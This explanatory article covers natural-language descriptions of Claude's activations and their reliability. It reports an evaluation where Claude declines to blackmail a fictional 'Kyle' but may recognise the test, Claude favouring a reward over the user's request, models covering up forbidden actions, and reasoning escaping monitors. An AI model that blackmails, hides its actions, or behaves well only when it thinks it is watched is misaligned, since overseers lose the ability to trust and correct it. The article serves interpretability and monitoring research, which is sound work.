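Emotion vectors can reveal only the 171 concepts that researchers chose in advance. A method that describes activations in ordinary sentences could also find things nobody thought to look for, which is part of what Chalmers wants thought logging to do.

One approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, as in *LatentQA*, but this requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid that requirement with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description matches what an activation encodes, so a description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

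Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to use them. If *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²).

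A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to repeat the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times. They edited the description to be about a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these to the model's activations made it replace "rabbit" with another word about half of the time, usually "mouse" or "house". But both words were in the edited description, so the edit may have directly made them more likely.

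Another experiment avoids this problem. When a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief behind the choice of number. That may be right, but only weakening the information about the reward would have the same effect, because Claude always gives an odd number without that system prompt. A stronger test would be whether the edit makes Claude avoid even numbers when the user has no preference.

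### How a fluent description can be false

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. In one example, the description of a text about Korean history referred to a specific historical source that the text didn't mention. Such an error can still help, because the name of a related source indicates roughly what the text is about. In the rhyme experiment, the description quoted an earlier line of verse that didn't exist.

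The descriptions often contain false details, and these didn't become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference wasn't consistent enough to be used to check individual claims.

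The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained information hidden in a private code. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or reordering their points reduced the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. On tests where researchers knew what the activations should contain, the descriptions became more informative with training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, for example, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%.

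These checks mostly cover claims about the text, which researchers can compare with the text itself. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and the method could get them wrong for two further reasons. First, the descriptions are written by a capable language model, which might draw a conclusion from the activations that the original model never drew, as a flexible probe can. Second, the variable being studied may account for very little of an activation, like the subtotal in Shalev Merin's word problems. A description could then omit its value or get it wrong and still reconstruct the activation almost as well.

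Descriptions can still suggest hypotheses that researchers then confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the answer began, as though Claude had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

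### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the method to the scenario with Kyle. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the idea that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it. If the model declined only because it recognised a test, the result would be weaker evidence that it would behave well in real use.

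Nobody knows what Claude believed, so the team checked whether the descriptions changed when its suspicion of being tested should have changed. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any description referred to a test. Positives were more common in evaluations than in real use, and less common after the team made the scenarios more realistic. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. That rate is low given that each session had 50 chances for a false alarm.

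The results are good evidence that Claude's activations carry information about whether a text looks like a test, but weaker evidence that Claude believes it is being tested. On standard benchmarks, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, which may only mean that Claude recognised a familiar kind of question. To show that this information affects whether Claude blackmails Kyle, researchers would need to change it in the activations and see whether Claude became more likely to blackmail him.

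### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. That earlier work produced attribution graphs. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems.

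Anthropic made the change partly out of concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

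Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear map per layer. The original lens estimates this map by measuring how small changes in the activations affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy estimates, so the new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate variables that a model uses in its reasoning. They describe the results as preliminary and have released the code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released trained autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can at least test the methods.

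Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, developing and using methods that inspect a model's activations directly becomes more urgent. Descriptions of activations could help, but they get details wrong too often to be relied on alone. False alarms do little harm if someone checks them against the transcript, but people have no reason to look for a thought that the description leaves out.
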